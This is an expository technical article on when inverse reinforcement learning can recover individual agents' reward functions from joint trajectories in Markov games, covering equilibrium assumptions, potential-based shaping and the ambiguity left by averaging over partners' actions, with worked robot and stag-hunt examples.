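# Identifiability of individual agents' rewards from joint trajectories in Markov games

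## Markov games, rewards and what an observer can record

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior, assuming that the behavior is optimal or nearly so. Labor economists use a version of it to infer workers' preferences from the jobs they accept, and engineers use one to program cars by studying expert drivers. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) lists both among the standard uses. Most of the theory concerns one agent acting alone. When several agents share an environment, each agent's best action depends on what the others do, which makes it harder to infer any one agent's reward. For example, even if a team member does its share in every recorded episode, an observer may not be able to tell whether it wants the team to succeed.

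### The game and its equilibria

The usual model of interaction between agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. A two-agent game consists of states s, actions a for agent 1 and b for agent 2, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and two reward functions, R1(s, a, b) and R2(s, a, b). Both agents see the state and act simultaneously. For example, suppose two robots stand by a crate, and each can lift or wait. If both lift, the crate reaches the truck with probability 0.9 and the episode ends; otherwise the crate stays on the floor. The team reward, which the robots are supposed to share, is 1 for a delivery.

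A policy gives the probability of each action in each state: μ(a | s) for agent 1 and ν(b | s) for agent 2. "Lift on 95% of occasions" is a policy for a robot. The two policies together make up the joint policy. An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards over time, and its expected value from state s is

V1(s) = E[ R1(s₀, a₀, b₀) + γ R1(s₁, a₁, b₁) + γ² R1(s₂, a₂, b₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

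If both robots always lift, both receive the team reward, and γ = 0.9, then V = 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × V, so V ≈ 0.99.

In a two-agent Markov game, each agent's return depends on both agents' policies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a two-state game between opponents in which one agent's policy earns 6.71 against a particular adversary, although no policy could guarantee more than 4.74 against an adversary that plays well. The surplus came from the adversary's mistakes. A team's success likewise depends on all its members' policies, so an observer cannot infer one member's reward function directly from it.

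A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium when neither agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the other's stays fixed. Both robots always lifting is an equilibrium, because a robot that waits only delays the delivery. Both always waiting is another, because a robot lifting alone moves nothing. Equilibria can also be bad for every agent, so a poor joint outcome is weak evidence of hostility. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both agents defect and get 1 each, when cooperating would have brought 3 each.

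### Agents that make mistakes

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to Nash equilibrium because it assumes that agents never take a suboptimal action. An observer who assumed Nash equilibrium would have to conclude that even a single recorded mistake was as good as the best alternative.

Much of the literature therefore assumes a soft best response, in which the agent picks better actions more often but not always. Write Q1(s, a) for agent 1's expected return if it takes action a in state s, its partner draws an action from ν, and both follow their policies afterwards. The rule is then

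ln [ μ(a | s) / μ(a′ | s) ] = [ Q1(s, a) − Q1(s, a′) ] / λ.

The log-odds of two actions equal the difference in expected return divided by the temperature λ. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples an agent earns 1 for matching its opponent's coin and loses 1 otherwise, and the opponent shows heads 70% of the time. Heads is then worth 0.4 and tails −0.4. At λ = 1 the gap of 0.8 makes the agent choose heads about 69% of the time, and at λ = 0.25 about 96%. (Garrido-Merchán and Yu and colleagues use the letter λ for the inverse of this number.)

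The rule can be derived in two ways. In machine learning, the agent maximizes its return plus λ times the entropy, or randomness, of its own policy. At a single state, it chooses probabilities q(a) to maximize the average of Q1(s, a) plus λ times the entropy of q. Setting the derivative to zero makes ln q(a) equal to Q1(s, a)/λ plus a constant, which is the log-odds rule. (Q1 must then include the entropy bonuses of later steps.) Economists instead assume that the agent maximizes exactly, but that each action's payoff includes a private random shock that the observer never sees. Kang proves that, for shocks from the Gumbel distribution on a matching scale, the two accounts yield the same policy and distribution of trajectories. An observer therefore cannot tell from the record whether an agent is randomizing or reacting to something the observer cannot see.

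When every agent gives a soft best response to the others, the joint policy is a quantal response equilibrium. A game can have several such equilibria, although *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi) and *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) both treat the equilibrium as unique. Suppose two agents each get 1 for picking the same of two options and 0 otherwise. At λ = 0.25 there are three equilibria. Both agents choose at random, both pick the first option about 98% of the time, or both pick the second about 98% of the time. Random choice is the sole equilibrium only when λ is at least 0.5. The error matters little to an observer of past play, who can see which equilibrium the agents reached, and the soft best response to a given partner policy is unique anyway. It matters more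 to someone forecasting what the agents will do next.

### What unlimited data gives

The observer records the joint trajectory, which is the sequence of states and all agents' actions, without rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains what can be learned from an infinitely long trajectory when there is one agent, and the argument carries over to games. The number of times the agent took action a in state s, divided by the number of visits to s, converges to the policy's probability of a in s. Counting next states in the same way gives the transition probabilities. Every state must recur infinitely often, and estimating the transitions also requires every combination of actions to recur infinitely often in each state. Soft best responses help because they give every action positive probability in every state.

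In the crate game, the observer might learn that robot 1 lifts 95% of the time, or at odds of 19 to 1. The logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so if the robot plays a soft best response with temperature λ, its expected return from lifting must be 2.94λ higher than from waiting, given the partner it actually had. Because the robot has only two actions, this difference is all the observer can learn about its reward from its choices in this state. The observer learns the difference only as a multiple of λ, since multiplying the reward and λ by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged. Theorists usually take λ as known or set it to 1.

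More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between two rewards that lead to the same joint policy. Kang notes, in proving the equivalence above, that the distribution of trajectories depends only on where play starts, the transitions and the policy. The reward therefore affects the trajectories only through the policy.

The observer also cannot learn what the agents would do in states that play never reaches. For example, if the robots never drop the crate, the recorded play will not include either robot's response to a broken crate.

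The record also omits what the agents believe about each other. In the coin game, heads is the right choice both for an agent that wants to match and expects heads and for an agent that wants to mismatch and expects tails, so agents with opposite rewards and opposite beliefs can act identically. Equilibrium assumes that each agent's beliefs about the others are exactly right, as Garrido-Merchán stresses, which lets the observer use the partner's recorded policy in place of the agent's belief. This assumption seems reasonable for partners with a long shared history but much less so for agents that have just met, and inferences about their rewards are correspondingly weaker.

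### Which rewards fit the record

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for a single agent. They called its central difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They noted that this set always includes the zero reward. All policies earn the same under a reward that is zero everywhere, so all of them are optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains in its account of their work. Similarly, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can establish that an agent's reward is not constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward "trivial" if every policy has the same expected return under it.

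The point also applies to the team member. If robot 1 has zero reward, always lifting is a best response to anything its partner does. So under exact optimality, a robot that always lifts could still be indifferent to the crate. Assuming soft best responses rules out zero reward, because a robot with that reward would lift only half the time, but it does not rule out a reward of 1 for each lift, wherever the crate ends up. What an observer can rule out therefore depends on the assumed choice rule as well as the data.

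The feasible reward set collects everything that survives: all reward functions under which the observed behavior is an equilibrium. For Nash play, Freihaut and Ramponi define it as the set of all pairs (R1, R2) such that, in every state and for every alternative policy μ′,

V1(μ, ν) ≥ V1(μ′, ν),

with the matching condition for agent 2. Each comparison holds the partner at its recorded policy. If the partner always plays one action, the record says nothing about agent 1's rewards against the others.

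Very different games can pass this test. In an earlier preprint, Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) consider the stag hunt, in which two hunters each go after a stag or a hare, and suppose that the observer sees both choose the stag. A reward table is feasible as long as neither hunter would gain by switching to the hare while the other hunts the stag. In an ordinary stag hunt, both hunting hares is a second equilibrium. One of their feasible tables instead gives both hunters −10 for that outcome. This table fits every observation, but it turns a coordination game into one whose equilibria include the mismatched pairs, with one hunter after the stag and the other after the hare.

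Two rewards are observationally equivalent when they predict the same recorded behavior. Under Nash play, observational equivalence is a stricter condition than feasibility, because the zero reward is compatible with any record but does not predict a specific one. Under soft best responses with the partner's policy given, the two notions coincide, because each reward then implies exactly one policy for the agent.

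A reward is identified when unlimited data determines it uniquely, possibly up to a stated class of harmless changes. The mildest is adding the same constant to the reward everywhere. Potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state, is a wider class that also preserves optimal behavior. Games add further ambiguity because an agent's choices depend on its rewards averaged over its partners' actions.

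### Three things an observer might want to know

Copying an agent in an unchanged environment requires only its recorded policy, not its reward. Cao and colleagues want the reward because environments change, and the agent may then choose a different policy. Knowing the exact reward and the rule agents use to choose actions would be enough to predict the agent's behavior in every such case. It would also show whether the agent shares the team's goals.

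Most forecasts do not require exact recovery of the rewards. To predict behavior after a particular change, an observer needs only the differences in reward that affect choices under the new conditions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) adopts this standard. In one of its examples, a ranger patrol must choose its policy before poachers respond, and two accounts of what the poachers want are equally useful to the rangers if they imply the same response. Even this standard cannot always be met. The paper proves that in some games, no number of observations of one fixed pair of policies can guarantee the side that moves first a near-optimal plan with probability greater than one half.

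The question about the team member is even narrower. It is only whether the member's reward is cooperative, rising with the team reward, or hostile, falling as the team reward rises. Villin and Dimitrakakis warn that the same behavior can come from a wish to help others, harm them or manipulate them. They place agents on a scale according to the weight each gives to the others' welfare. With two agents, the rewards are identical if both weights are 1, and the game is zero-sum if both are −1.

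This aim is not necessarily the easiest of the three, even though the answer is a single sign. An agent chooses its actions based on what those actions change, but its goodwill or hostility may lie in how it values its partner's actions. An observer can therefore predict everything the agent will do in the recorded setting and still not know the sign.

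## Potential-based shaping: reward changes that leave behavior unchanged

Engineers who train agents by trial and error often add rewards to the ones that define the task. A soccer program that earns a reward only when someone scores has little to learn from during most of a match, so its designers might add a bonus for moving the ball upfield. Such bonuses can backfire. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) recounts early experiments in which an agent could gain by repeatedly returning to a bonus area if leaving it carried no penalty. Designers therefore wanted to know which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The question also matters to observers who infer rewards from behavior, because they cannot detect an added reward that leaves behavior unchanged.

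### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard answer for a single agent. Take any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replace the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

R and R′ then have the same optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities. The agent collects the potential of each state when it arrives and gives it back when it leaves, so it gains nothing by going in circles. The reward here may depend on the next state s′, as a reward for delivering a crate does.

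The proof adds up the extra rewards along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so the return shifts by −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence where it starts, so this shift is the same for every policy and does not change which one is best.

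The expected return from an action shifts in the same way, to Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The gap between any two actions in a state is unchanged, and a soft best response depends only on those gaps. Shaping therefore leaves behavior unchanged whether an agent makes mistakes in this way or always acts optimally.

Only shaping terms affect returns in this way. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs* that if, for each starting state, an extra reward F has the same discounted total along every infinite path, then F must be a shaping term. If −Φ(s) denotes the total from state s, it equals the first step's extra reward plus γ times the total from the next state s′. So −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Similarly, the energy needed to move an object against a conservative force such as gravity depends only on the endpoints of its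 path.

### An agent that looks punished for success

Suppose an agent stands at a start state and can go to a goal or wait. Entering the goal pays 1. The agent then stays there forever at 0 a step, and waiting at the start also pays 0. Let γ = 0.9, and choose a potential of −5 at the goal and 0 at the start. The shaped rewards are:

- entering the goal: 1 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −3.5
- each step of staying there: 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − (−5) = 0.5

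The total, counted from the moment of entry, is −3.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = −3.5 + 4.5 = 1, as before. The rewards appear to punish the agent for reaching the goal and then gradually make up for it, but the agent acts just like one rewarded only for reaching the goal. Someone reading the rewards one at a time might be misled, because the running discounted total stays negative until the 16th reward.

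One can quickly check whether two reward functions differ only by shaping by comparing the discounted sum of their difference along pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end. Here the agent can wait and then enter, or enter and then stay. The discounted sum is 0 + 0.9 × (−4.5) = −4.05 on the first route and −4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −4.05 on the second. Jenner and colleagues show that if the sums match for every such pair, the rewards differ only by shaping, provided that any two moves out of a state can lead to a common state one step later.

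The example works only if the goal state keeps giving reward after the agent arrives. If the episode ended on arrival, the agent would receive −3.5 with no later reward to compensate, so it would do better to stay away. Grześ gives an example with two final states, which have rewards of 0 and 100 and potentials of 1,000 and 10, respectively. The agent prefers the state with zero reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes the problem.

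This matters even when the change only adds a constant c to every reward. In a game that never ends, that is shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so it leaves behavior unchanged. The crate game, however, ends on delivery. If each robot gets an extra 0.2 for every step that the game lasts, leaving the crate on the floor forever earns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, while always lifting earns about 1.21. An observer therefore has to know whether the agent's rewards stop when the recording ends.

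### Shaping in games

The telescoping sum depends only on the states, which are the same for all agents, so it doesn't matter who chose the actions. Adding a shaping term with potential Φᵢ to agent i's reward therefore shifts that agent's return along every joint trajectory by −Φᵢ(s₀). The Nash condition V1(μ, ν) ≥ V1(μ′, ν) compares two returns from the same state, so the shift cancels.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) prove in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, even if each agent has its own potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) reach the same conclusion for any number of shaped agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. Their proof takes one agent at a time, so it would also work with separate potentials, although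 Grześ reads the result as covering only a potential common to all agents. Shaping preserves the differences in value between an agent's actions, so soft best responses and quantal response equilibria are also unchanged.

Giving each agent a different potential can make a shared reward look as if the agents don't share it at all. In the example of the two robots and the crate, suppose the game continues in a "delivered" state instead of ending. Both robots receive the team reward of 1 for a delivery, but robot 1's reward is shaped with a potential of −5 in the delivered state and robot 2's with a potential of +5.

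| | Team reward | Robot 1's reward | Robot 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On delivery | 1 | −3.5 | 5.5 |
| Each step afterwards | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Discounted total from delivery on | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each robot ranks all joint policies exactly as the team reward does, including joint policies that neither robot has tried. Shaping alone therefore cannot make a cooperative agent hostile, as long as hostility means preferring joint policies that give the team a lower return. The robots still look like rivals when their rewards are compared step by step, because robot 2 gains from a delivery that gives robot 1 a large penalty, and from then on whatever one gains the other loses. A test based on single steps, such as the correlation between an agent's reward and the team's, can thus get the sign wrong.

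Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of returns only for a fixed starting state, because the shift −Φ(s₀) depends on where play begins. Under the team reward, starting with the crate already delivered is worth 0 and starting with it on the floor is worth about 0.99. Under robot 1's shaped reward, starting with the crate delivered is worth 5, while starting with it on the floor is still worth about 0.99. Learning which starting state robot 1 prefers would therefore reveal something about its potential, but a record of its actions does not.

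Potential-based shaping cannot be detected from equilibrium play, but it can affect which equilibrium agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents on a small coordination game. The first agent could take both of them to a safe payoff of 9 or to a state where they earned 10 for matching actions and −10 for mismatching ones. Without shaping, the learners reached the best equilibrium 72% of the time. A potential that favored coordination raised this to 100%, and one that favored mismatching lowered it to zero. With the second potential, the learners settled on the safe payoff, which is also an equilibrium, and never on mismatching. They did learn to mismatch when they received a bonus for it that was not potential-based.

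Watching agents learn does not reveal the potential either, at least for the standard learning rules. Devlin and Kudenko extend Eric Wiewiora's result about agents that learn by updating estimates of each action's return to games. Given the same experiences, a shaped agent chooses actions in the same way as an unshaped one whose initial estimates for each state were higher by Φ(s). An observer of the learning process therefore could not distinguish a shaped reward from higher initial estimates.

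### How little the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any addition other than shaping can change the optimal policy. The 1999 abstract qualifies this with the words "unless further assumptions are made", and in the version for games, Lu and colleagues claim only that there may exist some transition function and some reward function for which the change shows. This is much weaker than saying that shaping is the only thing an observer needs to worry about, which is how people sometimes read the converse.

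They prove this by constructing such a game. Player 1 can move from state 1 straight to state 3, where play stays, or take a detour through state 2. Suppose a bonus of 1 is added only for stepping from state 1 to state 2, which is not a shaping term. If the reward before any bonus is 0.5 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, player 1 goes straight without the bonus and takes the detour with it, so the bonus changes its behavior. If the reward for the direct route is 2 instead, player 1 goes straight either way, and an observer of that second game could not rule the bonus out. The other players' actions have no effect in this construction, so it is a single-agent problem and gives no information about ambiguities that arise from interaction.

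The original proof of the converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any state might lead to any other. Jenner and colleagues strengthened the converse by showing that shaping is still the only safe addition when the designer knows that some transitions are impossible, as on a grid where the agent cannot jump between distant squares. Their result requires, roughly, that wherever two next states are possible, the agent might be able to choose between them. "Safe" still means safe for every reward function and every set of transition probabilities that gives the impossible transitions zero probability.

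That standard suits a designer who adds a bonus before knowing the details of the environment. It is too strict for an observer with unlimited data, who knows the transition probabilities exactly and wants to know which other rewards fit this one game, because many more can fit. Grześ points out that an addition is harmless if its average over next states is the same for every state and action. For example, a bonus for sunny days is harmless if each day's weather is an independent draw that the agent cannot influence, even though the bonus is not a shaping term. In a game, a partner's action can have the same effect as the weather, which creates ambiguities specific to games.

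### The exact answer for one agent

For a single agent that plays a soft best response, Cao and colleagues replaced the one-sided converse with a complete description. Suppose the observer knows γ, the temperature λ, the transition probabilities and the policy π, and that π gives every action positive probability. Then the rewards compatible with the policy are exactly

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

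where v can be any function of the state and the average E is over next states.

To derive this, start from the value of a state for an agent that maximizes its return plus λ times the entropy of its policy. That value is V(s) = λ ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), and the soft best response is π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ]. Taking logarithms and writing Q as the immediate reward plus the discounted future gives

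λ ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

Solving for R(s, a) yields the formula with v = V, so every compatible reward has this form. Conversely, for any v, the reward R defined by the formula is compatible. Substituting v for V in the equation for the value gives λ ln Σₐ exp(ln π(a | s) + v(s)/λ) = v(s), because the probabilities sum to 1, so v is a solution. Discounting makes this solution unique, so v is the agent's true value function and π its policy.

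The policy thus gives no information about v. If two compatible rewards come from v₁ and v₂, they differ by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) with Φ = v₁ − v₂, which is shaping averaged over next states. Shaping is therefore the only ambiguity for this kind of agent. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

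The goal-state example makes the formula concrete. Let λ = 0.1 and suppose the agent at the start goes about 65% of the time and waits about 35% of the time. Three choices of v give three rewards that fit this record perfectly:

| v(start) | v(goal) | Going | Waiting | Staying at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.043 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.043 | −0.104 | 0 |
| 1.043 | 5 | −3.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

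The first agent likes reaching the goal. The second dislikes both actions, waiting slightly more, and the third is the agent that seemed to be punished for success. Setting v to zero, as in the second row, assumes that the agent considers only immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues note that many popular inference methods tacitly make this assumption. Such a method returns a valid member of the set, but there is no reason to interpret that reward as the agent's motive.

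The result depends on the agent's mistakes, because if it sometimes waits, we can infer how much it dislikes waiting. If the agent is exactly optimal and always goes, we can infer only that it prefers to go. Suppose the reward is 1 for going and 0 for staying. The reward for waiting could then be anything below 0.1, since waiting once and then going is worth that reward plus 0.9. Waiting rewards of −1,000 and 0.05 fit the behavior equally well, and none of the possible reward functions is a shaped version of another.

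### Scale

Multiplying an agent's reward by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal, so the scale of each agent's reward cannot be identified from Nash play. Under soft best responses, the scale is unidentifiable only if λ is unknown.

We cannot compare how much two agents care about an outcome when the scale of their rewards is hidden. If one robot lifts 95% of the time and has a temperature of 0.1, its expected return from lifting is about 0.29 higher than from waiting. Another robot that lifts only 73% of the time but has a temperature of 1 has a gap of about 1, more than three times as large. The sign of a preference is safer to infer, since multiplying rewards by a positive factor cannot turn a liking for deliveries into a dislike of them.

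### Which uses tolerate which ambiguity

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a single agent's reward leave each kind of data the same. The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for a particular use of the reward if all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer.

Skalse and colleagues let rewards depend on the next state, which allows one more kind of change. In the crate game, when both robots lift, the lift succeeds nine times in ten. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure therefore averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 9 for failure. They call this kind of change "S′-redistribution" because it moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average the same. Some of their results for unlimited data are as follows.

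| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behavior | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The same, plus positive rescaling |
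| A soft policy with known λ | All shaping, plus redistribution |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

In the three rows about whole trajectories, rewards on transitions that the agent can never reach can also vary freely. The comparisons come from a judge who chooses between two pieces of behavior, with log-odds proportional to the difference in return. Noise helps here for the same reason it helped with the agent that sometimes waits, because we can infer how close the two returns are from how often the judge errs. A judge who never errs provides only a ranking, which is not always enough to find the best policy. For example, payoffs of 0, 1 and 3 have the same order as payoffs of 0, 1 and 1.5, but an even chance of the top or bottom payoff is better than a sure 1 only in the first case.

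Every kind of data in the table is sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. Judging whether an agent is cooperative requires the ranking of all policies, not only the best one. When there is one agent, a soft policy with known λ is sufficient for this, because shaping and redistribution both preserve the differences in expected return between policies. An optimal policy is not sufficient. If a robot always lifts but could also have smashed the crate or waited, its policy shows that lifting is best for it, but not which of the other two it would prefer.

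Prediction in a changed environment tolerates the least ambiguity in the rewards. Suppose better equipment makes every joint lift succeed. The robot rewarded 1 for success now averages 1 per joint lift, but the robot rewarded 9 for failure averages 0, even though every teammate should welcome the change. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any state and action whose transition probabilities change, redistribution can give the new average reward any value. They conclude that data that does not rule out redistribution cannot guarantee successful transfer to new dynamics. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state.

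Shaping can also change behavior in a new environment, even though the 1999 theorem holds for all transition probabilities. The theorem requires the shaping term to depend on the state the agent actually reaches, but in Cao and colleagues' formula the reward is assigned to the action and already averages over the old transition probabilities. Take the first and third rewards from the table of three, and suppose that going now fails half the time and leaves the agent at the start. If each attempt gives a reward of 1, the agent goes about 84% of the time. If each attempt gives −3.5 and the goal gives 0.5 per step, the agent almost never goes. Observing the agent under a second set of transition probabilities could therefore distinguish these rewards, which were indistinguishable in the old environment.

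## What equilibrium play reveals: rewards averaged over partners' actions

For a single agent that plays soft best responses, shaping is the only ambiguity. Games add a second, much larger ambiguity. An agent that moves at the same time as its partner cannot adjust its action to the partner's, so its choices depend only on its rewards averaged over what the partner might do. Many different reward functions have the same average. If the agents play an exact Nash equilibrium, their behavior reveals even less.

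### Nash play in the stag hunt

Write a hunter's rewards in the stag hunt as follows.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter hunts stag | A | C |
| Hunter hunts hare | B | D |

If an observer sees both hunters go after the stag, the Nash condition gives one inequality per hunter, A ≥ B, and places no limit on C and D. In Freihaut and Ramponi's table with D = −10, the mismatched pairs are therefore also equilibria. Another feasible table has A = 2, B = C = 0 and D = −1. Hunting stag is then better whatever the partner does, so mutual hare hunting is no longer an equilibrium. A reward table can thus fit the observation and still add equilibria to those of the true game or remove some of them.

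The same pattern holds in any Markov game where the recorded play is deterministic. A reward is feasible for agent 1 exactly when some function V of the state satisfies

R1(s, a, b) = V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a, b] − G(s, a, b),

where G is the loss in return if the agents play (a, b) once and then go back to their recorded policies. G is zero for the recorded pair of actions. It is zero or positive where only agent 1 departs from the record, since otherwise agent 1 would gain by departing. Where the partner departs, G can be any number at all. (A formula in the paper's appendix sets G to zero in those cases, but that would exclude the paper's own table with −10.)

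These free entries can cause harm if someone uses an inferred reward to train new agents. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which two agents each choose between two options. If they match, each earns 2 or 3 immediately and then 1 per step forever. If they mismatch, both earn nothing. The observer sees both pick the first option. One feasible reward makes the mismatched pairs equilibria too, so agents trained on it might settle on mismatching. Under the true rewards with γ = 0.9, either agent could then gain 11 or 12 by switching. With γ = 0.99 the gain is 101 or 102, and it grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

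The paper states this result for any inference method that returns a non-constant reward. That is too strong, because the proof gives only one bad choice of reward, and a method can avoid such choices. For example, it could give each agent a reward of 1 for taking its recorded action and 0 for any other. Recorded play would then be the only equilibrium, and newly trained agents would reproduce it. But this reward only encodes the recorded policy, so it doesn't help predict what the agents would do if the environment changed.

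Rewards inferred from Nash play can still be useful in simple settings. In another experiment in the paper, two agents cross a three-by-three grid to reach their goals. Freihaut and Ramponi picked a feasible reward that favored the recorded actions by a wide margin, then put an obstacle in the middle of the grid. Agents that copied the recorded policies did badly because agent 1 never reached its goal. Agents trained on the inferred reward did better, especially when it was inferred from more data.

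### Why not require a reward to fit every equilibrium?

Freihaut and Ramponi consider a stricter definition, which keeps a reward only if every equilibrium of the true game is also an equilibrium under that reward. In the stag hunt, the equilibrium where both players hunt hare would add the inequality D ≥ C and exclude both odd tables above.

An observer can rarely apply this definition. The observed play comes from one equilibrium, and finding the others requires the true rewards, which the observer is trying to infer. Even if the rewards are known, computing a single Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, as the paper notes.

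The definition would also leave important questions open. Take a stag hunt with A = 3, D = 1 and B = C = 0. It has a third equilibrium, in which each hunter goes after the stag a quarter of the time and is indifferent between stag and hare. Indifference requires (A − B)/4 = 3(D − C)/4, so an observer who knew all three equilibria would learn that A − B is three times D − C, but not whether the hunters prefer catching a stag together (A) to catching hares (D). Neither hunter alone can move the pair from one of these outcomes to the other, so no equilibrium condition compares A with D.

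### The central equation

Soft best responses reveal more, as they do for a single agent. To see exactly what they reveal in a game, hold agent 2 at its recorded policy ν. The partner is then just another source of chance in agent 1's environment, and agent 1 faces a single-agent problem. Its reward for action a in state s is the partner-averaged reward,

Σ_b ν(b | s) R1(s, a, b),

and the transition probabilities are averaged over b in the same way. The expected return from a is therefore

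Q1(s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) R1(s, a, b) + γE[V(s′) | s, a, ν].

As in the single-agent case, a soft best response satisfies λ ln μ(a | s) = Q1(s, a) − V(s). Substituting for Q1 and rearranging gives

Σ_b ν(b | s) R1(s, a, b) = λ ln μ(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a, ν].

The right-hand side is Cao and colleagues' single-agent formula, with transitions averaged over the partner's actions. As before, V can be any function of the state. Behavior therefore determines the partner-averaged reward up to shaping, but gives no information about how the reward varies with the partner's actions around that average.

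Freihaut and Ramponi use the equation to describe every feasible reward. Choose any V, and choose any rewards for all but one of the partner's actions. The equation then determines the rewards for the remaining action b:

R1(s, a, b) = [λ ln μ(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a, ν] − Σ_{b′≠b} ν(b′ | s) R1(s, a, b′)] / ν(b | s).

The crate game shows how different the results can be. Suppose the robots get only one attempt, so there is no future to consider, and each lifts 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.37. The log-odds of lifting are 2.20, so lifting must be worth about 2.20 × 0.37 = 0.81 more than waiting, averaged over what the partner does. If waiting always earns 0, all three of these rewards fit robot 1's behavior:

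| What robot 1 is rewarded for | Lifting when the partner lifts | Lifting when the partner waits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering the crate | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Lifting, whatever happens | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Lifting alone | 0 | 8.1 | 0.81 |

The first robot is rewarded for the delivery. The third gets no reward from a joint lift, but it does get one when its partner stands idle, which happens one time in ten.

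Seeing which actions occurred together in the joint trajectory does not help the observer tell the three rewards apart, because each robot has to act before it sees what the other does. Given the state, their choices are independent, so both lift on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of occasions under all three rewards. If robot 1 instead moved second, it could respond to its partner's action. Under the first reward, it would lift about 92% of the time when its partner lifted and 50% when its partner waited. Under the second, it would lift 90% of the time in both cases. Under the third, it would lift 50% of the time when its partner lifted and almost always when its partner waited.

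Economists who study competition between firms have the same difficulty. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, consider a firm deciding whether to enter a market. Its profit might be higher when a rival is present, or it might not depend on the rival at all. If average profit over the rival's actions is the same in both cases, the firm's entry decisions look the same. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that the data identify the expected payoff, which has fewer dimensions than the payoff function, so economists need further assumptions to recover the payoff function.

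The weights in the average also matter. In Liu and Lin's data on US airlines, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations that included both it and American. American's profit when Southwest is inactive therefore gets a weight of less than 5%, so even a large change in that profit would have little effect on American's average.

### Counting the free dimensions

Agent 1's reward has one entry for each state and each pair of actions, which makes |S||A||B| unknowns. Its policy supplies |S|(|A| − 1) independent equations, as it would if the agent acted alone. The number of dimensions left free is

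|S||A||B| − |S|(|A| − 1) = |S| + |S||A|(|B| − 1).

The first term on the right comes from shaping, which allows one free number V(s) per state. The second comes from averaging. For each state and each of agent 1's actions, the observer learns at most the average of |B| rewards, which leaves |B| − 1 of them free.

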